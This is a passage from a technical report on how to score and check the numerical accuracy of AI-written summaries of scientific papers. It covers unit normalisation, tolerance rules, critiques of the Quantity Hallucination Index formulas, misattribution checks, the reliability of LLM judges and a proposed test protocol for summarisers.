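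Other mismatches occur only because the same number is written in different ways. Besides 0.37 and 37%, the rule treats "95%" and "95 percent" as different, as it does 2.5 and 2.50. Some journals print p-values without the leading zero, so the rule extracts "038" from "p = .038" and fails to match it with 0.038.

Superscripts are a more serious problem. Nakajima and Mizuno received the original abstracts in plain characters, while the models wrote superscripts and curved quotation marks. Before scoring, a clean-up step converted all the texts to plain characters, which turned 10¹⁶ into 1016. This does little harm when both texts write the number the same way. But a summary that lost the superscript and gave the value as 1,016 would count as correct, although it would be too small by a factor of about ten trillion.

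Searching for a number as a string of characters is cruder still. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* notes that such a search finds "1" inside "1.7", and the unit mV inside mVpp (millivolts peak-to-peak). The study rescored its results with a numerical comparison and the main figures didn't change, so a crude rule doesn't always distort a result, though nobody can know that without rescoring.

A program can also extract the wrong numbers. In the first version of Carstensen's paper, the scoring program compared most answers on one benchmark with the charts' category labels, which were years, instead of the plotted values. The corrected version withdraws the claim that every model tested had beaten an older specialised program on both benchmarks. Papers also contain many irrelevant numbers, such as reference numbers, page numbers and publication dates. A program that leaves these in the source's list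 will report a recall close to zero for any summary.

### Converting units and notation

A better program extracts each number with its unit and converts both texts to the same units. The rule-based checker in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* works this way:

1. It extracts each value with its unit.
2. It replaces unit aliases (M becomes mol/L) and writes out scientific notation.
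3. It pairs each quantity in the summary with one in the source.
4. It reports a unit error if the two measure different kinds of thing, such as a molar concentration and a mass per volume.
5. It reports a scale error if they differ by a factor of ten or more, that is, if |log₁₀(summary value / source value)| ≥ 1.

Changing 2.3 nM to 2.3 mM gives a ratio whose base-10 logarithm is 6, so the checker would report the change, but changing 0.37 to 0.73 gives a logarithm of about 0.3, so this error would pass the scale test.

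This checker accepted only 48.1% of correct summaries that gave a quantity in an equivalent form, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C. Since converting units is routine for software, the main problem is probably that the checker fails to find some quantities or pairs them wrongly. A small language model trained to classify such errors did even worse, at 36.5%, and usually misclassified the converted value as a change of scale. After further training on automatically converted examples, the model reached 98.2%.

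Some conversions also depend on context. A temperature of 95 °C is 368.15 K, but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K, not 283.15 K, so the program has to distinguish temperatures from changes in temperature.

The choice of unit can also change whether two numbers match. *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that gather scientific information, has mostly sensible scoring rules. They treat 0.25 as equal to 25% where the format is clear, convert units where the conversion is unambiguous and count conflicting units as a mismatch. But they also accept any two values that differ by no more than 10⁻⁶. In nanomolar, drug A's two IC50s differ by 42.8 and don't match. In moles per litre they are 0.0000000023 and 0.0000000451, which differ by less than 10⁻⁶, so the rule would treat them as equal. Fixing the unit in advance helps, provided the tolerance suits it. When scoring data extracted from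 solar cell papers, *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) converts each kind of quantity to a standard unit, such as seconds for time, and sets a separate tolerance for each field.

### Strict scoring and real errors

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) found that a scoring program rejected some correct answers, and that the same dataset also contained wrong answers in an acceptable format. Atta-Duncan rewrote the quantities in 3,600 arithmetic word problems in equivalent ways, such as 8230 as 8.23 × 10³, or 2 metres as 200 centimetres. The prompt asked five open-weight systems for a final line with a number and a unit, but didn't specify how to write the number.

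The strict scoring program could read 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴. It gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a score of 0.017 on the 1,000 problems with scientific notation. Atta-Duncan then applied a fixed audit, which removed formatting marks, rewrote "× 10⁴" as "e4" and ran the same program again. The score rose to 0.988, so almost all of the apparent failures were correct answers in a common notation that the program couldn't read.

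Unit conversion produced real errors. When the problem used a smaller unit than the answer required, Mistral Small 4 was right only 69.9% of the time, even after the audit. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten (96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000). In one case, it multiplied 11 boards by 330 centimetres and answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. The program could read that answer, so a format check alone would have accepted it.

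A lenient matching rule can miss power-of-ten errors. To match "3 million" with "3,000 thousands", Long and colleagues let numbers differ by a factor of 100, 1,000 or a million in either direction. This may be reasonable for their financial reports, but applied to Mistral's answers, it would have accepted 169 of the 265 power-of-ten errors. It would also accept 2,300 nM for 2.3 nM.

The tests used short invented problems and mostly small models, so the error rates are weak evidence about summaries. The unit errors are still a good reason not to let a summariser convert units unless a program checks the result.

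### How much tolerance?

Many scoring programs accept a number that is close enough to the right one. Carstensen shows how much the results can depend on what counts as close. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, on 529 charts for two general models and DePlot, an older program built to turn charts into tables.

| Tolerance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano | DePlot |
|---|---|---|---|
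| 1% | 74.8 | 31.7 | 82.8 |
| 2% | 83.0 | 42.9 | 85.1 |
| 5% | 89.0 | 56.7 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 92.1 | 64.6 | 87.7 |

DePlot is clearly better than Sonnet at 1% and clearly worse at 10%. Nothing about the answers has changed, only the rule.

Carstensen also calculates how a 5% error can affect a later analysis. If two groups have means of 20.0 and 22.0 and a standard deviation of 5, the standardised difference is 2/5 = 0.40. If the means are off by up to 5% in opposite directions, it could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.82, so the effect could vanish or double. Some tolerance makes sense for charts, because reading the height of a bar is approximate, but it is harder to justify when the source prints the number and the model only has to copy it.

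Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a score for summaries called the Quantity Hallucination Index. It accepts a number that matches in any of four ways:

- **Exact:** the values are the same after normalisation, as with 2,500 and 2.5K.
- **Epsilon:** the values are within 5% of each other.
- **Derived:** the value follows from the source by arithmetic, as when a summary adds the revenue of two quarters.
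- **Temporal:** two expressions refer to the same date, such as "last Tuesday" and the date itself.

The 5% rule works poorly for scientific results. It counts p = 0.051 as a match for p = 0.049 because they differ by only 4%, although they fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It also counts 205 adults as a match for 212, but rejects the fair rounding of 0.37 to 0.4 because the difference is 8%.

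Derived matches are useful for figures such as "about twenty times more potent", but a program that derives too many values can match a wrong number by chance. The nine numerals in the source passage form 36 pairs. Adding, subtracting and multiplying each pair, and dividing it in both orders, gives up to 180 further values. If a summary doubled the drug's effect to 0.74 mmol/L, a program that searched all these values would find a match, because the limits of the confidence interval add up to 0.74.

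One of Solatorio's rules handles approximation more neatly. Under it, a number may differ from the source by a set amount only if the text says "about", "approximately" or something similar, so the reader knows that it isn't exact. His rounding rule is less careful. It rounds both numbers to the same number of decimal places and compares the results, so at one decimal place 0.44 would match a source value of 0.37. Rounding only the source value, to as many digits as the summary shows, and then requiring equality is safer, because it would accept 0.4 in this example but reject 0.44.

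### The formulas behind the Quantity Hallucination Index

After matching the numbers, the index compares three texts: the source, a human-written reference summary and the machine-written summary. Let S, R and G be how many numbers each contains, in that order. Combined letters count the numbers that texts share, so RG is how many the reference and the machine summary have in common. The index calculates five factors:

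| Factor | Formula | All three texts agree | All numbers invented | Matches reference, not source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractiveness (E) | 3·SRG / (S + R + G) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive hallucination (P) | 2·RG / (R + G) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Over-focus (O) | 2·SG / (S + G) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative hallucination (N) | (G − RG − SG + SRG) / G | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lost focus (L) | (R − SR + SRG) / (R + G) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

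The last three columns apply the formulas to simple cases in which each text has the same number of values. In the "all numbers invented" case, the reference and the source agree with each other. The index treats E and P as desirable and the other factors as faults:

score = (eᴱ + eᴾ) / (eᴱ + eᴾ + eᴼ + eᴺ + eᴸ)

Higher scores are supposed to mean fewer errors. In the three cases, the formula gives:

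- All three texts agree: (e + e) / (e + e + e + 1 + e^0.5) = 5.437 / 10.804 ≈ 0.503
- All numbers invented: (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1 + e + 1) = 2 / 6.718 ≈ 0.298
- Matches reference, not source: (1 + e) / (1 + e + 1 + 1 + e^0.5) = 3.718 / 7.367 ≈ 0.505

The index gives invented numbers a low score. But if the reference contains the same unsupported numbers, a summary whose numbers are all absent from the source scores slightly higher than a perfect one. Under this report's definition of faithfulness, the perfect summary should score higher.

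Two of the factors seem wrong. Over-focus should count numbers that the summary took from the source but the reference left out. Its formula counts every number the summary shares with the source, so it penalises a summary for being faithful. Katwe and colleagues' matching formula for relations subtracts the overlap with the reference, and this one probably should too. Lost focus should count reference numbers that are missing from the summary, but its value is 0.5 when none are missing and 0 when all are missing.

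The formulas also conflict with the reported results. Even if E and P were both 1 and the other factors were all 0, the score would be only 2e / (2e + 3) ≈ 0.64, yet the paper gives a score of 0.95 in one of its worked examples. The program that produced the results may therefore differ from the published formulas, which makes the validation hard to interpret.

That validation used news articles, not scientific papers. Katwe and colleagues combined the quantity index with similar indices for names and relations, then compared the result with human ratings of 16 summarising systems. The composite had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the average rating, the highest of any measure they compared. With so few systems, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The average covers coherence, fluency and relevance as well as consistency, which is the rating closest to faithfulness.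 The composite's correlation with consistency was only 0.25. The quantity index alone had a correlation of 0.39 with the average and 0.07 with consistency, so there is little evidence that it identifies summaries with wrong numbers.

### A rule for each kind of value

The rule for matching a number should depend on what the number measures, because no single tolerance suits both a p-value and a head count. The rules below draw on examples from this and earlier sections, but nobody has tested them as a set.

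| Kind of value | Count as a match if | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | The comparator agrees, and the source value rounds to the summary's without reaching or crossing 0.05 | 0.04 for 0.038 | 0.05 for 0.049 |
| Dose | The values are equal after an exact unit conversion | 2,500 micrograms for 2.5 mg | 2.5 g for 2.5 mg |
| Count | The values are equal, ignoring separators and spelling | "twelve" for 12 | 47269 for 47279 |
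| Measured effect | The source value rounds to the summary's, and the change is small compared with the standard error | "about 0.4" for 0.37 | 0.44 for 0.37 |
| Identifier | Every character agrees, or a naming database lists both as the same thing | SEPTIN2 for SEPT2 | BCL1 for BCL2 |

A program can put losses of precision in a separate category rather than marking them "right" or "wrong". Examples are "p below 0.05" where the source has 0.038, and "about 200 adults" where it has 212.

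If the source gives no standard error, as with drug A's IC50s, it is safest to require the summary to keep every digit. Rounding also must not change a confidence limit to the value that means no effect, as rounding 0.02 to 0.0 would.

Approximate matching is especially risky for identifiers. The perovskite database pairs the layers of a solar cell partly by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. This is reasonable for finding the corresponding layer, but with gene names, allowing a distance of one would match BCL1 with BCL2. Ignoring capitals would likewise match CO with Co.

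For a calculated figure such as "about twenty times", the summariser can state the calculation (45.1 / 2.3) and a program can repeat it. The program then doesn't have to search through every combination of numbers in the source.

A program can't always identify what kind of value it has found. *SciExplore* instructs the scorer to mark a mismatch when in doubt. This is also a sensible default for checking summaries, because they contain few numbers and a person can quickly look up the ones that fail.

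All of these rules would accept the 2.3 nM in the flawed summary, because the digits and the unit are correct. The scoring instructions in *LOOMSUM* therefore also require a number to refer to the right metric and entity, which can't be checked by comparing values alone.

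## How can a check tell that a number is attached to the right finding?

A check has to compare both the number and the words around it to detect that the 2.3 nM in the flawed summary of drug A belongs to EGFR-T790M, not EGFR-L858R.

### Comparing the surrounding words

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built such a check for papers written by AI research agents. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems. The benchmark's developers published the agents' files, so readers can look up where a number in a paper came from.

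The researchers did this for the 256 numbers from the first section, which came from 18 papers. They set aside 45, mostly settings rather than results, and found the right source for 158 of the rest. Of the 53 numbers left, 47 were in the agent's files but described something else, and only six weren't in the files. For example, one paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the matching entry in the files was a computing time of 1.57 seconds. Such misattributed numbers made up 89% of the 53, which falls to the four in five given earlier after adjusting for how the sample was drawn.

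Simply searching the files for each value was almost useless, since it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. The paper's adjusted estimates for its two samples are 87% and 95%. The better checker works in four steps:

1. It takes each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and records the words around it, or the row and column labels if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to that number.
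3. It scores how well the words in each entry's label match the words around the number.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the real one. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The score for each entry is

shared words / √(words in either text × words around the number).

The checker certifies a number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy.

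The earlier table of findings extracted from the drug A paper can stand in for the result files. Removing common words from the flawed claim about potency leaves the words "potent", "EGFR", "L858R" and "IC50".

| Row label | Value | Shared words | Words in either text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC50 for EGFR-T790M | 2.3 nM | 2 | 5 | 2 / √(5 × 4) ≈ 0.45 |
| IC50 for EGFR-L858R | 45.1 nM | 3 | 4 | 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75 |

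The checker would score only the first row, because only its value matches the claim. The score of 0.45 is far above the threshold. The only decoy in the table is 2.5, the dose in milligrams, and its row shares no words with the claim. The checker would therefore accept the misattributed IC50. An untested version for summaries could also score the rows whose values don't match. Here the row for 45.1 nM matches the claim's wording better than the row for 2.3 nM, which is a good reason to flag the claim.

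On the agents' papers, the original checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them were right (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the numbers it didn't certify were also right (57% in one sample and 72% in the other). Automatically deleting a number that fails this check would therefore be a mistake, and a person needs to look at it instead.

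The decoys and the word scores prevent different errors. Without the decoys, the checker accepted 18.9% of deliberately wrong values instead of 1.3%, although the share of certified numbers that were right did not change.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best-matching entries for each number and asked it to judge the source. It accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers, far more than the checker did, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The checker accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers. On claims not used to tune either method, both methods accepted 52 numbers, and 51 of them were right.

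A summary of one paper should be easier to check because a value usually has only a few possible sources, but it is harder to match the descriptions of those values. Result files have precise labels, whereas a paper can spread the description of a value over several pages and a summary can reword it. For example, "a drug-resistant form of the tumour" shares no words with "EGFR-T790M". The researchers tried comparing meanings instead of exact words, using a general-purpose measure of similarity, but that version certified 21 numbers where the original had certified 57. The checker also skips whole numbers, so it would never check the figure of 212 adults.

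### Checks that use a language model

Malin and colleagues describe several checks that rely on a model to compare meanings:

- **Entailment:** a model decides whether the source supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.
- **Question answering:** a model writes questions about the summary, answers them from both texts and compares the answers.
- **Fact extraction:** a program turns both texts into short records, such as "EGFR-L858R, IC50, 2.3 nM", and compares those.
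- **LLM judge:** a general language model reads both texts and rates the summary or lists its errors.

All four can in principle catch the wrong IC50. The answer to "What was the IC50 for EGFR-L858R?" is 2.3 nM in the summary and 45.1 nM in the source. But the answer to "What IC50 did the study find?" could be 2.3 nM in both, in which case the check would miss the error. Malin and colleagues warn that question-answering checks depend on the quality of both the questions and the answers.

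Splitting a summary into single claims makes an error harder to miss when the rest of the text is good. The flawed summary's one sentence makes separate claims about the marker, the p-value, the IC50 and the relative potency. Each claim has to keep its context, because "the IC50 was 2.3 nM" becomes true if the mutation is left out. Splitting also produces many claims. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) extracted 3,786 from 104 hospital discharge records, about 36 per record.

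Entailment checks seem weak on numbers. According to Liu and colleagues, they can detect swapped names and reversed negations, but changes in quantity are still difficult to detect. In *Faithful by Design*, the best of three entailment scores had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the annotator's overall ratings of clinical trial summaries.

LLM judges do better at rating overall quality. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* found that OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with clinicians about as well as expert raters agree with one another, and took 22 seconds per summary instead of ten minutes. But a good overall rating doesn't mean every number is right. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the most accurate judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of individual sentences, depending on the dataset.

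A model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same summary. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open models by having each judge the same news summaries three times with the same prompt. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.8 usually counts as good. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Turning off randomness made the verdicts repeatable but no more accurate.

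### How often do models notice one wrong value?

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered numbers in true claims from fact-checking sites and asked models whether evidence supported the claims. The table shows how often five of the models rejected a claim. A good checker would reject every altered claim and none of the originals.

| Model | Original claim | Random number of the same length | Wrong number written in words | Minus sign added |
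|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 89% | 86% | 33% |
| o3 | 24% | 89% | 85% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 97% | 84% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 91% | 73% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 91% | 69% | 63% |

The detection rates overstate how well the models distinguish altered claims from correct ones, because the models also rejected many correct claims. GPT-5 rejected claims with an added minus sign only slightly more often than unaltered ones. Only 51 claims had an added minus sign, and some models may have taken it for a formatting error, but in a summary the same change can turn a fall into a rise. Showing the models examples of altered claims helped, but it also led them to reject more correct claims. With reasoning turned on, the share of added minus signs that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught rose from 59% to 88%, while the share of original claims it rejected rose from 28% to 37%.

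Detection also depends on the kind of number. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), four models caught between 71% and 98% of planted wrong percentages, but only 49% to 86% of wrong dollar amounts. Wrong names may be easier to catch than wrong numbers. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) found that one judge typically gave a news summary 2 out of 5 if it had a swapped name and 3 if it had a swapped number or date. But they kept only summaries whose rating had changed, so these figures leave out the errors that the judge ignored.

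An LLM judge needs access to the source to check a number. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors such as tenfold doses and swapped units in records of AI agents working with patient data. Ghafouri scored six open models by paired discrimination, the share of faulty records a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals it flags. When given only the agent's final answer, the judges flagged 56% of correct records and scored about zero. When given the agent's actions and the patient data, they flagged only 6–8% of correct records and scored roughly 0.6–0.8. Misreported clinical values were still the hardest errors to detect. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered the score for those errors by 0.18, perhaps because a plausible explanation made the wrong value more convincing.

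Showing a detector the right answer makes the task easier still. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, report 95.6% accuracy on answers about company filings, but their detector's prompt included the correct answer. An earlier version missed 5% to 47% of errors, depending on the type, and caught small edits more reliably than large rewrites. In the benchmark they started from, wrong answers were twice as long as right ones, so a detector could do well by judging length.

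Scoring a text against a list of criteria can miss a wrong value that no criterion mentions. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an answer to a medical question with a hundredfold dose error scored the same as the safe original. In another test in the paper, removing the criteria about specific facts raised how often right and wrong answers to hard questions tied from 3.6% to 39%. For drug A, "reports the IC50s accurately" is therefore a weaker criterion than "gives 45.1 nM for EGFR-L858R".

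Judges may find omissions harder to detect than wrong values. Ghafouri cites a study in which judges of AI-written clinical notes detected added and altered content but did little better than chance at detecting missing content.

All these tests used planted errors, which may differ from those that models make on their own. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) compared the two. The researchers removed facts from conversations between doctors and patients, so that a summary could contain details the conversation no longer supported. They also collected errors that models had made while summarising normally. General-purpose detectors performed poorly, and a detector's success on planted errors didn't reliably predict its success on natural ones. Detectors that used a language model to count unsupported facts remained effective on natural errors.

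To test whether a check catches misattributed numbers, one could swap a drug's two IC50s in the source and leave a correct summary unchanged. The summary would then misattribute the values, but its wording would still be natural. Removing facts from the source would produce unsupported additions instead.

### Wrong numbers in AI reviews

A reviewer of a scientific paper usually has no source to compare it with, so they have to look for numbers that contradict one another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested twelve reviewing systems. Some were given a one-sentence request for a referee report, others detailed instructions. The table shows the share of numerical errors that some of the systems caught.

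| System | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 56% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 79% | 84% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 42% | 42% |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 91% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 13% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 58% | 58% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Its own template | 0% | 2% |

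Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, could write and run programs in both cases, but on the astrophysics papers it did so only with the detailed instructions. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false.

The planted citation errors are closer to errors in a summary, because they misreport what another paper says. On the astrophysics papers, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could also have retrieved the papers, but never did. On the machine-learning papers, the retrieving system had no advantage, possibly because the models already knew that literature. Few models will know the details of a new paper, so a system that checks a summary of one should be required to open the paper.

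Reviewers can also mention a wrong number without treating it as a problem. *PaperAnchor*, which found that wrong numbers barely affect review scores, collected 1,374 reviews of 60 papers in several versions. For two of the three models, five wrong numbers lowered the score by less than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. In a pilot test, a model that saw the original and altered versions side by side usually preferred the original. This suggests that an overall score from a judge is a poor check on numbers, and that a direct comparison works better.

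*PaperAnchor* proposes that a writing agent supply each number with a short program that recalculates it from the raw data. In a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed, two models agreed that 13 were wrong and 193 were right. Rerunning the programs caught 12 of the 13 errors, while searching for a matching stored value caught one. Each method wrongly flagged about 12% of the correct numbers.

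People then recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors. The programs caught 14 of these, and an audit by Claude Opus 5.5 caught the other two, which were calculations of the wrong quantity. One correctly counted 14 data series, but the sentence meant the 12 distinct ones. As with the misattributed IC50, the number didn't match what the sentence described.

The check also worked only when it ran automatically. In 24 papers with up to six planted errors each, no errors remained when the check ran after every edit. When the main writing model could choose whether to run it, about three errors per paper remained, as many as with no check. For a summariser, the equivalent of the program would be a link from each number to the passage it came from, or a stated calculation such as 45.1 / 2.3.

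### Checking numbers against one another

A check can find some errors without the source, because reported statistics depend on one another. The program Statcheck uses this dependence to find inconsistent p-values. The GRIM test, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe it, flags means that are impossible for the sample size. If 28 people give ratings in whole numbers, the ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 97 gives a mean of 3.46 and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so a reported mean of 3.47 must be wrong.

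GRIM can't check drug A's effect, because the marker isn't measured in whole numbers. But the confidence interval implies a p-value. The standard error calculated from it in the first section is 0.179 to three decimal places, so:

z = 0.37 / 0.179 ≈ 2.07

p ≈ 0.038

Here z is the effect divided by its standard error, and the p-value is two-sided and assumes a normal distribution. The estimate should also lie midway between the limits, and it does, since (0.02 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.37.

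| Change in a summary that gives all the figures | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| 0.37 becomes 0.73 | The estimate is outside the interval |
| 0.37 becomes 0.27 | The interval's midpoint is 0.37, and the implied p-value is 0.13 |
| p = 0.038 becomes p = 0.38 | The implied p-value is 0.038 |
| 0.02 becomes −0.02 | The interval includes zero although p is below 0.05 |
| mmol/L becomes µmol/L | Nothing |
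| The whole result moves to another drug | Nothing |

The check needs some tolerance because the printed figures are rounded. Depending on how the estimate and the interval width were rounded, the implied p-value could be anywhere from about 0.033 to 0.044, so the check would miss a change from 0.038 to 0.039. The formula assumes a roughly symmetric interval. For a ratio, such as a hazard ratio, the same calculation works on the logarithms. Small trials may need a different distribution.

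The main weakness of checking whether related statistics agree with one another is that it can miss misattribution. If a summary attaches an estimate, its interval and its p-value to the wrong finding together, they still agree and the check passes. The IC50s can't be checked this way because they have no related statistics. The check also doesn't work when a summary leaves out the values it needs. The flawed summary of drug A passes because it gives neither the interval nor an exact p-value. If a summary does fail, running the same check on the paper shows whether the inconsistency was already there.

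### A test for a summariser

A proper test of a summariser measures both how often its summaries contain each kind of error and how well the automatic checker detects those errors. The following protocol draws on the studies above, but is untested as a whole.

A check can start with about 60 papers that can't have been in the model's training data, including some with many similar results. Before anyone reads the summaries, the checker lists five values that each summary must contain, with their units, conditions and labels. The resulting 300 values are enough to estimate a 3% error rate to within about two percentage points. If none are wrong, the true rate is probably below 1%. These margins are slightly optimistic because values from the same paper aren't independent, so adding papers is better than adding values per paper. Showing that one prompt has a 3% error rate and another 1% would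 take about 760 values for each prompt.

Generate the summaries with the prompt and settings intended for real use. Two people should then compare them with the papers without knowing which model or prompt produced them. A single annotator isn't enough. When the first annotator in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study relabelled 20 numbers, five labels changed, and every change was towards "wrong source". Calculate a separate rate for each kind of error:

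omission rate = listed values missing from the summaries / listed values

alteration rate = altered values / values in the summaries

misattribution rate = misattributed values / values in the summaries

For drug A, the list might contain the effect, its interval, the p-value and the two IC50s. The flawed summary omits the interval and the IC50 for EGFR-T790M, so its omission rate is 2/5. One of the three values it contains is misattributed, so its misattribution rate is 1/3. Its alteration rate is zero if "about 0.4" counts as fair rounding and "p below 0.05" as a loss of precision. Unsupported additions and losses of precision need separate counts.

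Tests of the checker should use copies of summaries that both people judged correct, with one error planted in each copy. Most of the wrong numbers should be plausible. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined two collections of model errors and found almost no extra or missing digits or wrong units. In one collection, most of the wrong numbers had the same number of digits as the right ones. Other copies should have only harmless changes, because *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for testing LLM judges, showed that a judge that detects real errors well can still react to irrelevant ones.

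| Planted change | Kind | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The two IC50s trade places | Misattribution | Comparison of surrounding words, or a question about each mutation |
| 0.37 becomes 0.73 | Alteration | Value matching, or the interval |
| nM becomes mM | Alteration | Unit comparison |
| EGFR-T790M becomes EGFR-T970M | Alteration | Exact matching of names |
| The confidence interval disappears | Omission | List of required values |
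| 2.5 mg becomes 2,500 micrograms | Harmless | None |

A checker needs a separate score for each kind of change, based on paired discrimination so that it gets no credit for flagging everything. False alarms matter a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose a summariser gets 30 of 1,000 values wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the wrong values but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 24 wrong values and about 48 correct ones, so about two out of three alarms will be false. A person therefore has to check every flagged value, and a random sample of the others to estimate how many errors the checker missed.
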